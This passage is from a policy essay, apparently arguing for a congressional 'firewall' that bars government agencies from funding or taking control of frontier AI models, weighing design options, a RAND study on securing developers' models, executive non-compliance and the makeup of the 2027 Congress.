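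| Flat funding ban | Mostly blocked | Blocked unless Congress adds one | Blocked if the ban covers models obtained by order | Blocked if the ban overrides consent | No effect |
| Exception that expires | Less tempting, since a lawful route exists | Limited in time | Less tempting | No effect | Less urgent |

On this record, the best combination is a permanent funding ban with a usable exception that expires. The ban should also cover models that an agency obtains through testing or a compulsory order. A developer could still sell access, but only under a separate agreement that cannot be signed while the agency is responding to an attack on the developer.

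Congress could also reduce the temptation to use the models by choosing a different agency to guard them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, compares four ways to protect AI developers. It predicts the most security from compulsory standards under a new institute in the Commerce Department, with inspections and government penetration tests. Voluntary cooperation would cost companies much less but protect them least. An institute that set standards and inspected security would have little use for the models itself. It would still need the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers, but much of that could reach the developer as warnings, without giving anyone from the agency access to the weights. The Atomic Energy Commission kept finished bombs away from the armed forces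 on the same principle, though the arrangement broke down during the Korean War.

No wording can prevent a later Congress from passing a new statute, and none should, since openly changing the law is part of a legislator's job. A more immediate problem is that the executive might not obey the law. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has denied that Congress has the authority to impose some of the limits in the last defence act, and has refused to follow other directions. Congress cannot itself enforce a statute against a president who ignores it, so it would have to withhold money, investigate or impeach. Its power to withhold money is another reason to write the firewall as a spending rule.

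The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be better placed to pass a firewall than the present one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, and an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and surveillance. But if President Trump vetoed a firewall, overriding him would take up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators, even with every Democrat in favour.
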